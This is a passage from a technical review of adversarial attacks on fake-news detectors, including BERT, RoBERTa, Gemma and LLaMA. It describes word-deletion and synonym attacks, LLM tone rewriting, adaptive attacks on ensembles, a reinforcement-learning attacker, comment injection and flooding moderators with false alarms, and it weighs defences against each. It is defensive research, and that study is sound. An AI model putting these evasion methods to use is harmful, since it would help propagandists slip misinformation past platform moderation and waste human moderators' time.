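The detector in the running example rates the full article 83% fake. Removing "shocking" lowers the score to 55%, removing "exposed" to 67%, and removing "video" to 71%. Removing "featured" changes nothing, and removing "said" raises the score to 90%. Ranking the words by how much their removal lowers the score gives the same order as ranking them by weight, because this detector adds up the weights of single words. With a neural detector, the ranking holds for only one article and can change after the first edit.

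Ranking an article's words takes one query per word plus one for the full text, so a 415-word article needs 416 queries. In tests by Przybyła and colleagues, DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells important words, used about 390 queries per news article. The articles averaged 314 words, so most of those queries probably went into the ranking.

This method can miss redundant words, as it may have done in the spam experiments. When either of two words is enough to produce the label, removing only one doesn't change it. Using a vote among overlapping detectors deliberately creates the same difficulty for an attacker. If the platform shows only the winning label and the margin is wide, deleting any single word has no visible effect, but if it also shows the share of votes, the attacker can rank words much as before.

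Removing several words at a time should reveal such pairs. LIME, a common tool for explaining classifiers, removes random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the results. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) compared LIME with removing one word at a time and found that neither was consistently better. Against a BERT detector of rumours, the attack succeeded on 70% of texts with LIME, using about 16,300 queries per text, and on 90% with one-word removal, using about 5,900. On a fact-checking task, LIME led to slightly better edits but needed more than seven times as many queries.

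### Measuring whether the message survives

Once an attack has chosen a word, it has to find a replacement that keeps the meaning. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database. TextFooler looks for words that occur in similar contexts and have the same part of speech. BERT-ATTACK uses a language model to suggest words that fit the surrounding text, which keeps the sentence fluent but does not guarantee the same meaning. For example, both "admitted" and "denied" fit the gap in "the minister ___ taking the money".

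Because these constraints differ in strictness, a raw success rate favours whichever attack changes the text most. The BODEGA benchmark, by Przybyła and colleagues, corrects for this with its BODEGA score, which multiplies label change (1 or 0), semantic similarity and character similarity.

To measure similarity in meaning, the benchmark pairs up the sentences of the two versions and averages the pairs' scores from BLEURT, a program built to grade translations. Character similarity is 1 minus the number of single-character edits divided by the length of the longer text. All three factors lie between 0 and 1. The final figure is an average over all texts, with failed attacks counting as zero.

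The headline "Radioactive dust approaching from the Mediterranean!" has 52 characters. Changing "approaching" to "coming" takes seven character edits, so character similarity is 1 − 7/52, or 0.87. Deleting "approaching" and a space takes twelve edits, which gives a similarity of 0.77. If the label changes and BLEURT is 0.9 in both cases, the overall score is 0.78 for the replacement and 0.69 for the deletion. The score therefore penalises deleting a long word more than replacing it with a short one, even when readers would not miss the word.

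The results for SCPN, an older program that paraphrases whole sentences, show why success rates must be corrected for similarity to the original text. SCPN changed the label of 82% of news articles, the second-highest success rate of the eight attacks in the benchmark. But its meaning similarity was 0.09 and its character similarity 0.02, so its BODEGA score rounded to zero.

The score has a weakness with long articles. If a false claim is in one of twenty sentences, ruining that sentence lowers the average similarity by at most 5%, even though the message may be completely lost.

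### Deleting words

Samadi and Sullivan (2024), in *Evaluating Text Classification Robustness to Part-of-Speech Adversarial Examples*, tested deletion separately from other edits, though on reviews instead of news. Their CNN classified IMDB film reviews, Amazon product reviews and Yelp business reviews as positive or negative.

Samadi and Sullivan first deleted ten random words from each of 99,000 copies of IMDB reviews, which fooled the CNN in 13% of the copies. The deleted words included at least one noun in 82% of those successes and at least one verb in 78%. They concluded that the CNN was most vulnerable to the loss of nouns and verbs. But nouns are common. If one word in five is a noun, ten random deletions include a noun 89% of the time, whether or not the attack works. The percentages alone therefore don't show that nouns matter more than other words.

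In the main experiment, Samadi and Sullivan trained a second network on the CNN's outputs to predict which deletions were likely to succeed. They then used this network to rank random deletions of nouns, verbs and adjectives in new reviews, and tested the CNN on the 100 highest-ranked edits.

| Deletion rate | IMDB accuracy | Amazon accuracy | Yelp accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 97% | 91% | 92% |
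| 1% | 54% | 85% | 81% |
| 5% | 73% | 70% | 55% |
| 10% | 62% | 58% | 18% |
| 15% | 61% | 43% | 15% |

These figures overstate how many reviews a writer could disguise. The ranking included 100 versions of each of 100 reviews, so the top 100 edits may come from a few easy reviews. At 15% accuracy, the CNN mislabelled most of the selected edits, but this does not measure the share of vulnerable reviews. Selecting edits this way may also explain why deleting 1% of the words did more harm on IMDB than deleting 5%.

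The experiment also differs from word removal in news. Samadi and Sullivan replaced each deleted word with a placeholder, and the spam experiments showed that some networks react very differently to a placeholder than to a word deleted without a replacement. They also didn't check whether the reviews kept their meaning. A review is less likely to do so than a news article, because a single adjective can express the reviewer's whole opinion.

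Koenders and colleagues tested deletion on false statements, but they removed the least important words first. They report that the attack worked on every statement their three detectors had classified correctly. Their description does not make clear whether the label changed or the detector only became more confident about a meaningless fragment. Fazla and colleagues allowed both deletions and replacements in their attack and did not report results for the two separately.

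None of the three experiments tested the attack that overlapping detectors are supposed to stop, in which an attacker deletes the most important words from a fake article until the label changes.

### Replacing words

In 2021, Koenders and colleagues tested attacks on about 40 false statements from fact-checking sites. Their detectors were RoBERTa, BERTweet (a related model trained on tweets) and Flair, which builds word representations from characters. They reported successful attacks as a share of all statements, including those the detector had already misclassified. The table excludes those statements, as is usual for attack success rates.

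| Attack | What it changes | BERTweet | RoBERTa | Flair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler | words, for similar ones | 100% | 95% | 92% |
| PWWS | words, for synonyms | 91% | 79% | 69% |
| DeepWordBug | letters | 91% | 90% | 33% |

Flair was less vulnerable on average, as Koenders and colleagues reported, but the difference is large for misspellings and small for TextFooler. There were so few statements that one more or one fewer successful attack changes a figure by two or three points. The researchers also acknowledged that readers would notice many of the edits, such as one that changed an action star's name to "Christelle Chan".

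Przybyła and colleagues later ran the same kind of test on a much larger scale. BODEGA has four tasks with about 400 texts each for the attacker:

- news articles, which count as non-credible if journalists judged the publisher strongly partisan
- single sentences from news articles, some of which use a propaganda technique
- claims that come with evidence from Wikipedia, which either supports or refutes them
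- Twitter threads about events such as the 2015 Charlie Hebdo attack, some of which start from a rumour

Four detectors faced every attack: BERT, a small network called BiLSTM that reads the text in both directions, and two sizes of Gemma, a language model that Google released in 2024. BERT-ATTACK had the best combined score on three of the tasks. Its results, averaged over the detectors, were:

| Task | Success rate | Meaning similarity | BODEGA score | Queries per text |
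| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News articles | 90% | 0.63 | 0.56 | 910 |
| Propaganda sentences | 72% | 0.69 | 0.46 | 76 |
| Claims with evidence | 83% | 0.72 | 0.57 | 153 |
| Rumour threads | 62% | 0.42 | 0.25 | 860 |

On propaganda sentences a genetic algorithm, which breeds better edits from earlier ones, did slightly better at 0.49. It took 887 queries per sentence.

Rumour threads were the hardest to attack. Przybyła and colleagues suggest that each post in a thread gives its own indication of credibility, so the attacker has to change many of them. If they are right, this redundancy is some of the best evidence in the benchmark for spreading a classifier's decision over many words. Length alone doesn't provide such redundancy, because news articles are also long and were among the easiest texts to attack. Length may even help the attacker. In 13 of the 20 best-scoring edits to news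 articles, the attack changed the meaning only of sentences that were not crucial to the story.

Most of these figures count any change of label, including real news relabeled as fake, but a propagandist needs fake news to be labeled real. An early version of the benchmark gives success rates against BERT for all news articles and for non-credible ones alone. The strongest attack, BERT-ATTACK, did about equally well on both, succeeding on 96% of all articles and 95% of the non-credible ones. Weaker attacks did worse on non-credible articles. BAE, which can also insert words, succeeded on 60% of all articles but 34% of the non-credible ones, and DeepWordBug succeeded on 29% and 20%.

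Most attacks commit to one edit at a time. BeamAttack, which Fazla and colleagues extended from an earlier program, searches more thoroughly by keeping several partly edited versions of the text and developing the most promising ones. It then picks the successful version closest to the original by BLEURT score. It can also skip an important word if changing it does not help.

Fazla and colleagues tested the attack on the BODEGA tasks, with a slightly different set of propaganda sentences, and on a collection of posts about Covid-19. The hardest model to fool was a RoBERTa classifier already trained on attacked texts, a defence known as adversarial training.

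| Task | BERT-ATTACK, success | BeamAttack, success | BeamAttack, meaning similarity | BeamAttack, queries per text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News articles | 67% | 100% | 0.72 | 4,597 |
| Propaganda sentences | 32% | 97% | 0.55 | 10,287 |
| Claims with evidence | 79% | 100% | 0.84 | 499 |
| Rumour threads | 41% | 87% | 0.69 | 15,458 |
| Covid-19 posts | 68% | 100% | 0.72 | 6,491 |

Judging by BERT-ATTACK alone, adversarial training looks like a good defence for some tasks. Compared with ordinary BERT, it roughly halved the attack's success rate on propaganda sentences, from 70%, and also lowered the rate on news articles, from 96%. BeamAttack removes nearly all of that advantage, but it needs more queries and makes worse edits. On news articles, the meaning similarity between its edited texts and the originals was 0.86 against BERT and 0.72 against the adversarially trained RoBERTa.

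The paper's headline success rate of over 99% is too high. The rate was 97% over all tasks and detectors, and 80% on rumour threads with BERT. Automatic scores also overstate how well the attack preserves meaning. In a sample of the edited texts, all of them claims with evidence, human raters judged that only 7% kept their original meaning.

A platform could limit how many versions of a text a user may submit. This would lower the quality of BeamAttack's edits before it stopped them from working. In a test on 30 propaganda sentences against the same RoBERTa, a narrow search with about 530 queries per sentence still succeeded 93% of the time, with a BODEGA score of 0.44, while a search with 16,500 queries always succeeded and scored 0.55. Only a much lower limit would be likely to stop the attack. Real platforms also give less information per query than the benchmark does.

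Most of the successful edits changed a single word. In news articles, they changed 4.8% of the words on average, or about 15 words in an article of typical length. With a 90% deletion rate, the smoothing method certified a median of six edits of any kind on unreliable news. A certificate of that size would cover the single-word changes but not a change of 15 words.

Many of the replacements removed a telltale word and also added evidence for the wrong label, as good words do in spam. "Facts" appeared as a new word in 559 cases and "advertisement" in 488, probably because they push the detector towards one of the labels.

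### Rewriting the tone

Language models can rewrite a whole article without changing its claims. In the SheepDog project, Wu and colleagues tested this by having a language model rewrite fake stories in the style of CNN or The New York Times and real ones in the style of the National Enquirer or The Sun. They also built a detector, also called SheepDog, to withstand such changes.

In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) changed the emotional tone of articles instead. They told a language model to rewrite articles to sound positive, negative or neutral without changing any facts. An expert checked ten rewrites of each kind and found no altered facts in the neutral ones but some in the negative ones, mostly in quotations.

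The first experiment treated fake articles as the positive class and real articles as the negative class. The articles came from two collections, PolitiFact (90 test articles about politics) and GossipCop (1,584 test articles about celebrities). F1 scores are averaged over both classes and given as percentages.

| Detector | PolitiFact, original | PolitiFact, rewritten | GossipCop, original | GossipCop, rewritten |
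| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa | 81.3 | 59.8 | 74.1 | 58.0 |
| SheepDog | 89.9 | 78.4 | 77.1 | 70.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 (8B) | 72.7 | 67.7 | 54.4 | 50.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 58.4 | 53.3 | 46.8 | 41.4 |

LLaMA and Qwen are general language models that classified texts as fake or real without any training for the task. Their performance dropped the least when words were removed, but it was lower to begin with.

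F1 falls both when a detector misses fake articles and when it flags real ones, so a lower F1 does not necessarily mean that more fake news got through. Tahmasebi and colleagues counted every change in LLaMA's answers, which is enough to calculate how many fake articles it flagged in each version.

| Tone of the fake articles | Flagged, PolitiFact | Flagged, GossipCop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 22 of 45 (49%) | 267 of 792 (34%) |
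| Positive | 25 of 45 (56%) | 438 of 792 (55%) |
| Negative | 30 of 45 (67%) | 505 of 792 (64%) |
| Neutral | 16 of 45 (36%) | 201 of 792 (25%) |

LLaMA would have flagged fake articles more often if they had been rewritten in a more positive or negative tone. Its lower F1 in the opening test must therefore come from real articles that it called fake once they sounded negative. Only a neutral tone helps the attacker. Of the fake articles that LLaMA had flagged in their original form, 45% on PolitiFact and 48% on GossipCop escaped detection after neutral rewriting.

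This is consistent with the ISOT results, where sober news-agency prose distinguished real news from fake, and a writer who used it throughout could defeat a vote among detectors with different vocabularies.

Neutral rewriting had the opposite effect on SheepDog. On the PolitiFact articles, it detected 88% of fakes before rewriting and 98% after, but the share of real articles it classified correctly fell from 91% to 69%. On GossipCop, it classified just 7% of the real articles correctly after rewriting. Tahmasebi and colleagues conclude that detectors classify neutral articles as real, which is true of LLaMA and Qwen but not of SheepDog. Perhaps the rewriting leaves traces of a language model's style that SheepDog classifies as signs of fake news, but the experiment can't show whether this is the cause.

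### Training on rewritten text

The obvious defence is to train the detector on the kind of text the attacker will produce. SheepDog is a RoBERTa model trained on both original and restyled articles. In the opening test on tone, an attack it had not been trained for, its F1 fell by 11.5 points on PolitiFact and 6.4 on GossipCop, compared with 21.5 and 16.1 for plain RoBERTa. Training on changes of style therefore gave partial protection against changes of tone.

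Tahmasebi and colleagues' own defence, AdSent, removes an article's tone before classifying it. They use a language model to rewrite every training article neutrally, then fine-tune LLaMA on the rewritten articles. In use, AdSent rewrites each incoming article in the same way, so the writer's choice of tone should no longer matter. In a side experiment that supports this, LLaMA's F1 on articles that a language model had first made positive or negative and then neutral was within two points of its F1 on articles made neutral directly.

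| Test articles | SheepDog, F1 | AdSent, F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PolitiFact, original | 89.9 | 89.9 |
| PolitiFact, neutral | 83.0 | 87.8 |
| PolitiFact, four publisher styles | 79.9–82.4 | 84.4–87.7 |
| GossipCop, neutral | 39.6 | 78.3 |

AdSent did better than SheepDog on the publisher styles, even though only SheepDog had trained for them. The PolitiFact test set has only 90 articles, so AdSent's lead of four or five points there is a difference of about four articles. Its larger lead on GossipCop is more convincing.

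The neutral rewriting may not have caused these gains. AdSent uses a LLaMA with eight billion parameters, many times the size of SheepDog's RoBERTa, and Tahmasebi and colleagues report no result for a LLaMA fine-tuned on the original articles, so the better scores could come from the bigger model. On neutral articles, the gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. AdSent caught 84% of the neutral PolitiFact fakes, fewer than SheepDog's 98%. A platform would still prefer AdSent, since SheepDog wrongly flagged nearly a third of the real articles, but the result is not evidence that AdSent is harder to evade.

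AdSent's tests also used fixed rewrites. An attacker who knew about the neutral rewriting could look for wording that still misleads the detector afterwards, much as BeamAttack found edits that got past adversarial training. The platform also has to pay for a rewrite of every article it checks, and a rewrite that alters a quotation could change how the detector labels a true story.

### Larger and newer detectors

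Gemma classified unedited texts slightly better than BERT in most of the BODEGA tasks, but Przybyła and colleagues did not find that larger models were reliably more robust to attack. They report averages across all four detectors. Fazla and colleagues list the results for BiLSTM and BERT separately, so the average for the two Gemma models can be calculated by subtraction. This average should be accurate to within about two points if both papers used the same runs for BiLSTM and BERT, which seems likely because their figures match.

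| Task | Attack | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma, both sizes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News articles | BERT-ATTACK | 98% | 96% | 83% |
| News articles | DeepWordBug | 53% | 29% | 25% |
| Claims with evidence | BERT-ATTACK | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| Claims with evidence | DeepWordBug | 58% | 53% | 7% |
| Rumour threads | BERT-ATTACK | 79% | 44% | 63% |
| Rumour threads | DeepWordBug | 24% | 23% | 15% |

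Gemma was more robust than BERT to misspellings in all three tasks, by a wide margin on claims with evidence. With replaced words, it was more robust on news articles but less robust on the other two tasks. Whether a bigger model is more robust therefore depends partly on the type of edit. A plausible reason is that a model trained on more text has seen more typing errors and can handle them, whereas a new word makes the input genuinely different.

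The results on tone conflict in a similar way. LLaMA lost less F1 than the much smaller RoBERTa. It scored higher than RoBERTa on the rewritten PolitiFact articles (67.7 to 59.8) but lower on the rewritten GossipCop articles (50.4 to 58.0). SheepDog, also a RoBERTa, beat both general language models on both collections, before and after the attack. Training for the task seems to have mattered more than size. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the comparison may not hold for the language models a platform could use now.

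### Changing the facts and keeping the style

The attacks so far try to keep the claim and change the wording, but a few researchers have done the reverse. In *Fake News Detection via NLP Is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*, Zhou and colleagues (2019) changed the facts in articles in three ways but kept the style the same. They altered details such as people, times and places, swapped the subject and object of a sentence, and invented or removed causal links. They found that such changes could get past Fakebox, a detector that judged articles by their language.

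Flores and Hao (2022) took a similar approach in *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models*. They negated statements, swapped the names of political parties and changed adverbs, then checked whether BERT detectors responded. The detectors did not respond properly to the negations or the swapped parties. Schuster and colleagues' experiment with inserted and deleted negations, described earlier, had a similar result.

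CheckList, one of the ready-made attacks used by Koenders and colleagues, changes names, numbers and places. It was the least successful of their attacks, changing the label of 21% of the statements that BERTweet had correctly labelled false, 8% for RoBERTa and 3% for Flair. These results make the detectors look robust, and "false" was probably still the right label in most cases, since changing a number in a false statement seldom makes it true. But a detector that ignored names and numbers altogether would also look robust on this test.

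The same ambiguity affects any defence against word removal. If the label stays the same when "not" is removed, it can be wrong for one of the two versions, as in the earlier example of the minister and the bribe, but it still counts as a success in a robustness test. An ensemble could therefore raise its certified budget by relying less on the claims in an article.

Testing both directions would expose this. The label should stay the same when only the wording changes, and it should change when an edit makes a true statement false. BODEGA's claims with evidence come closest to allowing such a test, because the detector receives the relevant facts along with the claim. On this task, however, BODEGA sometimes counts a correct response as a failure. In one of its best-scoring attacks, the evidence described *Hannah and Her Sisters* as a film from 1986, and the attack changed the year in the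 claim from 1986 to 1987. The detector correctly switched from "supported" to "refuted", but BODEGA recorded this as a successful attack. In 5 of the 20 best-scoring edits for this task, the meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply, so a detector that responded accurately to changes in the facts would look more vulnerable than it was.

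## Experiments with attackers who adapt to the defence

Most of the attacks described so far target a single detector. An ensemble can withstand such an attack simply because the attack wasn't designed against it.

Suppose a platform combines the votes of the detector from the running example and two others. One of the others was trained without "shocking" and "exposed" and gives "video" and "featured" weights of 1.5 each. The other was trained without "shocking" and has weights of 0.8 for "exposed", 1.2 for "video" and 1.0 for "featured". All three have the same weight for "said" and the same constant.

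| Words deleted | Detector with all words | Without "shocking" and "exposed" | Without "shocking" | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | fake, 3 to 0 |
| "shocking", "exposed" | −0.7 | 1.6 | 0.8 | fake, 2 to 1 |
| "video", "featured" | 0.9 | −1.4 | −0.6 | real, 2 to 1 |

A tester who reused the two deletions that fooled the original detector would wrongly conclude that the vote had stopped the attack. An attacker who knows all three detectors deletes "video" and "featured" instead and succeeds with the same number of deletions. This pair is easy to find by averaging each word's weight over the three detectors, which gives 1.13 for "video", 0.83 for "featured", 0.57 for "exposed" and 0.47 for "shocking". Although "shocking" is the best word to delete against the original detector, it is the worst of these four against the ensemble.

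In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker therefore targets the whole system and has any information a real attacker could have. The worst-case voting bound covers such an attacker because it holds whichever words the attacker removes. A measured success rate covers one only if the experimenters chose well which words to remove.

### Combining weak defences

Image-recognition researchers ran into this problem first. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They studied two combinations whose components were designed to work together and a third made up of three independent defences. An adaptive attacker defeated all three combinations, and each of their components, with small changes to the input.

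*ATHENA* (2020) is more optimistic about combining defences. It trains each classifier on images altered in a particular way, applies the same alteration to new images, and combines the classifiers' results, for instance by majority vote. Two or three such classifiers rarely cover every type of attack, but *ATHENA* argues that a large and varied collection can, because each classifier makes up for the weaknesses of others. This supports using more classifiers, but it doesn't answer He and colleagues' objection, because a collection that covers many known attacks may still fail against one designed to defeat the combined vote.

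These results are old and apply only partly to word removal. An attacker can affect every member of an image ensemble at once by changing every pixel slightly, but a writer who deletes ten words cannot affect a detector that takes none of those words as input. The finding by He and colleagues is therefore a warning mainly about text ensembles whose members all take the whole article as input.

### Averaging out random choices

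A platform can also try to confuse the attacker by choosing a detector at random for each submission, as in the small spam experiment with two filters. The attacker then learns less from each answer, but can submit again.

With the three detectors above, a random choice would flag the version without "shocking" and "exposed" two times in three, and the version without "video" and "featured" one time in three. If the attacker submits a version n times, the standard error of the observed share is

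√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the true share. With 40 submissions of each version, the two shares differ by about three standard errors, and the attacker would pick the better version more than 99% of the time. Always giving identical texts to the same detector would not prevent this, because the attacker could add a different harmless word to each copy.

Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *SHIELD*, developed a more elaborate kind of randomness for neural networks. They keep a trained network as it is, except for the last layer, which they replace with five small classifiers called heads. The output is

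(1 ÷ K) × Σ αⱼwⱼyⱼ

where K is the number of heads, yⱼ is the score from head j, wⱼ is a weight that depends on how well that head suits the text, and αⱼ is a partly random number between 0 and 1. A setting called the temperature controls how unevenly the α values fall. Near zero, almost all the weight goes to one head. Training also pushes the heads to rely on different parts of the text. For BERT, all this adds only about 8% to the size of the network.

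The defence is meant to disrupt the attacker's search. Of the 14 ready-made attacks in the experiments, 13 edit a text step by step and use the detector's response to choose the next edit. If the mixture of heads shifts with every edit, the attacker can no longer tell which edit changed the detector's response.

Le and colleagues tested SHIELD on film reviews, hate speech and clickbait headlines, but not on fake news. The table shows accuracy under attack, averaged over the three collections and three attacks (TextFooler, DeepWordBug and PWWS).

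| Network | Unprotected | Random weighting only | Varied heads only | Both (SHIELD) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN | 24% | 34% | 35% | 46% |
| RoBERTa | 21% | 36% | 43% | 62% |

Randomness and variety each helped, and they helped more together. On unedited texts, SHIELD scored about the same as the original networks.

The comparison with ordinary ensembles is more relevant to overlapping detectors. A single RNN, a network that processes words in order, was 27% accurate under the same attacks, and an ordinary ensemble of five was 24% accurate. Training the five to respond to different features of the text raised accuracy to 36%. Training them instead to differ in the probabilities they gave to the less likely labels raised it only to 28%. Variety in the features the members use seems to matter more than the number of members, which is encouraging for a defence that gives each member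 a different vocabulary.

However, SHIELD's gains depended heavily on whether the attacker needed feedback. Across the nine combinations of RNN, BERT and RoBERTa with the three collections, average accuracy under TextFooler rose from 21% to 50%. Under SCPN, the sentence paraphraser and the only one of the 14 attacks that doesn't search, it rose from 36% to 39%. SHIELD apparently makes damaging edits harder to find rather than less damaging. It would therefore probably do little against a propagandist who has a language model rewrite the whole article, since that requires no search.

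Le and colleagues chose the temperature for each dataset by how well the network withstood TextFooler and DeepWordBug. Both were also among the test attacks, so this choice may also have improved the defence's results.

Le and colleagues argue that an attacker learns nothing new by repeating a query, since SHIELD always ranks its heads the same way for the same text. But if the ranking depends only on the text, the heads and their weights form one fixed detector, and an attacker who has the weights can attack it like any other. An attacker can average out anything that is truly random. None of the 14 attacks in the experiments used either method. The voting bound also does not cover SHIELD, because all its heads share the layers that process the text.

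### An attacker who learns from practice

An attacker who keeps posting to the same platform can build up expertise about its moderation. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Know Thine Enemy*, simulated this with XARELLO, a program that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). XARELLO first practises on a detector and learns which replacements tend to fool it, whereas BERT-ATTACK and similar programs start afresh with each text. Przybyła and colleagues had in mind large operations such as Russia's Internet Research Agency.

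XARELLO works as follows:

1. For each position in the text, a language model proposes 20 replacements. A position can hold a whole word or a piece of one.
2. A neural network estimates the reward for every possible replacement, and the program usually makes the one with the highest estimate.
3. The reward is 1 if the label changes. Otherwise it is the amount by which the detector's score moved in the right direction.
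4. The program compares the reward with its estimate and adjusts the network.

During practice, the program makes five attempts at each text, with up to five edits per attempt, and goes through the practice texts 20 times. The network no longer changes during the actual attack. The program first makes short attempts of up to five edits, then longer ones if those fail.

The experiments used the four BODEGA tasks. The table compares the XARELLO and BERT-ATTACK attacks on BERT and the smaller Gemma model (two billion parameters).

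| Task | Detector | BERT-ATTACK, success | XARELLO, success | BERT-ATTACK, queries | XARELLO, queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims with evidence | BERT | 77.0% | 99.5% | 147 | 7 |
| Claims with evidence | Gemma | 83.2% | 99.5% | 192 | 7 |
| Propaganda sentences | BERT | 69.7% | 96.2% | 80 | 30 |
| Propaganda sentences | Gemma | 72.4% | 98.6% | 78 | 15 |
| Rumour threads | BERT | 43.9% | 43.6% | 774 | 632 |
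| Rumour threads | Gemma | 72.5% | 49.2% | 703 | 539 |
| News articles | BERT | 96.5% | 58.3% | 648 | 564 |
| News articles | Gemma | 90.5% | 75.7% | 943 | 374 |

Practice helped XARELLO greatly on short texts. Without it, XARELLO needed 74 queries per claim against BERT and succeeded 86% of the time. On news articles, practice raised its success rate against BERT only from 56% to 58%, and BERT-ATTACK did far better without any practice. An article can fill all 512 positions that XARELLO reads, so there are about 10,000 possible replacements at each step, and five edits seldom change the label. XARELLO therefore gets few large rewards to learn from. This result reflects a weakness of XARELLO more than the strength of news detectors, and Przybyła and colleagues suggest longer attempts during practice.

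The query counts exclude the queries the attacker makes while practising. For a task with 3,200 practice texts, 20 rounds of 5 to 25 edits per text come to between 320,000 and 1.6 million edits, and the detector has to respond to each one. The figure of seven queries per claim therefore applies only after this practice. A platform could make practising harder by limiting queries, and it could make what the attacker has learned obsolete by retraining its detector.

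XARELLO cannot delete or add words. Przybyła and colleagues left both out to keep the number of options manageable, although they consider deletion one of the most natural ways to change a text's form and keep its meaning. Some of the edits XARELLO learned still come close to removing telltale words. In 67 successful edits of propaganda sentences, it often replaced emotive words with bland ones such as "new" and "big". Around half of these replacements were ungrammatical, and it also produced many non-words, including "hypoclipically" for "hypocritically".

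The experiments ran the attack against single detectors, but its design does not require a single detector. If the network were trained against several detectors that vote, and received the vote share, it would learn which edits change the most votes. Choosing detectors at random should not stop the attack either, because the network learns an edit's average reward over many texts, which evens out the randomness without submitting any one text repeatedly. Both points are inferred from the attack's design, and the experiments did not test them.

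### Why attacks transfer

An attacker who cannot practise on the platform's detector can practise on a copy trained on similar articles. Experiments have found that adversarial examples made for one detector can fool another, which contradicts Przybyła and colleagues' claim that such examples don't transfer.

Le, Wang and Lee (2020), in *MALCOM*, attacked detectors that read both an article and its comments. Their attacker cannot edit the article, so it posts a comment written by a language model. The model is rewarded during training for comments that resemble real ones, stay on topic and fool a surrogate detector that the attacker controls. The attacker then uses the same comments against five other detectors that were not used to train the language model.

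On articles about celebrities and on rumours about breaking news, these comments led the unseen detectors to output "real" 89% of the time on average, compared with 97% for the surrogate. But copying a genuine comment from a related real article already worked 74% of the time, and the paper's baseline was at 54%. The detectors were weak to begin with, at 61% to 78% accuracy, and the articles in this test had no other comments to dilute the malicious one's effect.

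Some attacks transferred much less well. One that adds the same phrase to every comment succeeded 94% of the time against the surrogate but only 77% against the unseen detectors, probably because the phrase exploited quirks of the surrogate.

Comments also bypass any defence that counts changes to the article. The comments in MALCOM's collections are 5 to 20 words long, while a smoothed detector with a 90% deletion rate can certify against at most six inserted words. A detector that takes comments as input would need a separate limit on how much they can influence the label.

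All the detectors in the MALCOM experiments, including the surrogate, trained on the same data. Le and colleagues defend this simplification by arguing that reliably labelled fake news is scarce and comes from fact-checkers, so people who build detectors tend to use much of the same material. If that is right, sharing a corpus is realistic, and it also explains much of the transfer. If "shocking" is four times as common in a corpus's fake articles as in the real ones, nearly any method trained on that corpus can learn this habit of the publishers, though different methods may weight the word differently.

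Voting helps much less when the detectors fail on the same articles. If an attack fools each of nine detectors 30% of the time and their failures are independent, it fools a majority about 10% of the time. If all nine fail on the same articles, it fools a majority 30% of the time, the same rate as for a single detector.

In a small study, *Can Fake News Detection be Accountable?*, Bogaert, Carbonnelle and colleagues at the Belgian university UCLouvain trained two detectors, a logistic regression and an LSTM. They used 3,500 articles from 207 blacklisted websites and 3,500 from the New York Times and the Guardian, all from around the 2016 US election. The two detectors' lists of telltale words overlapped heavily but were not identical.

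In one example, the logistic regression gave a mocking article about Hillary Clinton a 90% probability of being fake, and the LSTM gave it 65%. Changing "Hillary" to "Mrs" and "orderly" to "neat" lowered these probabilities to 55% and 45%, so only the LSTM changed its label. Changing "Hillary" to "Mrs" and "advisor" to "minister" changed the logistic regression's label. Making all three edits would probably change both labels, but the researchers did not test this or a vote between the detectors. The attack worked on all five articles they tried, changing at most 15 words in each.

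Automatic synonym replacement, tested on 100 articles, fooled the LSTM on 22% and the logistic regression on 32%. The test did not use the best available language models, and some replacements were ungrammatical, so these figures probably understate what an attacker can do today.

Bogaert and colleagues were mainly concerned with accountability, meaning whether a platform can answer for what its detector does. They argue that accountability is especially hard to achieve for fake news because the category has no clear definition. In their experiments, an attacker could change even politically loaded words like "Hillary" without arousing suspicion. Accountability may also help attackers, because if a platform lists the words behind a decision so that honest writers can contest it, propagandists can use the same list to choose which words to delete.

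When the detectors in an ensemble have overlapping training data, whether an attack on one also works on the others depends on the kind of edit. Giving each detector a separate vocabulary limits the transfer of word deletions, however similar the training data, because deleting a word directly affects only the detector that uses it. Separate vocabularies don't limit the transfer of a change in style.

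### Setting off false alarms

As well as resisting attacks, a platform might use attack detectors, which check whether a text looks as if someone has edited it to fool a classifier. One detector removes words one at a time and looks for unusual changes in the classifier's output. Another replaces rare words with common synonyms and flags the text if the classifier becomes much less confident. Flagged texts go to a human moderator.

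In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) used the attack detector's alarms against the platform. The attacker tries to trigger the detector while leaving the classifier's label correct. A moderator who sees enough alarms about correctly labelled texts may stop trusting the detector.

RedHerring finds the word whose removal most reduces the classifier's confidence and uses a language model to suggest words that could go next to it. It adds a suggested word that triggers the alarm but leaves the classifier's label correct. If no suggestion does both, it keeps the one that comes closest and moves to the next position.

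Rusert tested three attack detectors on news topics and film reviews. He counted an alarm on an edited text as an error if the classifier still labelled the text correctly. By this measure, RedHerring lowered the detectors' accuracy by 39, 62 and 39 points on average, while the classifiers became 3 to 8 points more accurate. In the most extreme case, a detector's accuracy fell from 87% to 9%. The alarms were literally correct, since someone had edited the texts, but they wasted moderators' time, as the attacker wanted.

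A simple check of the classifier's confidence restored detection accuracy to as much as 80% without retraining. But RedHerring was not designed to get past that check, so this defence, like the ones RedHerring exposed, has not been tested against an attack designed to beat it.

A narrow vote margin among overlapping detectors may mean that someone has deleted words, so it can serve as an alarm. An attacker could exploit this alarm by deleting just enough words from many articles to narrow the margin without changing the label. The articles would still be labelled "fake", so this would not spread them directly, but it would fill the moderators' queue. The alarm therefore needs a limit on how many cases it sends to moderators.

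### When both sides keep changing

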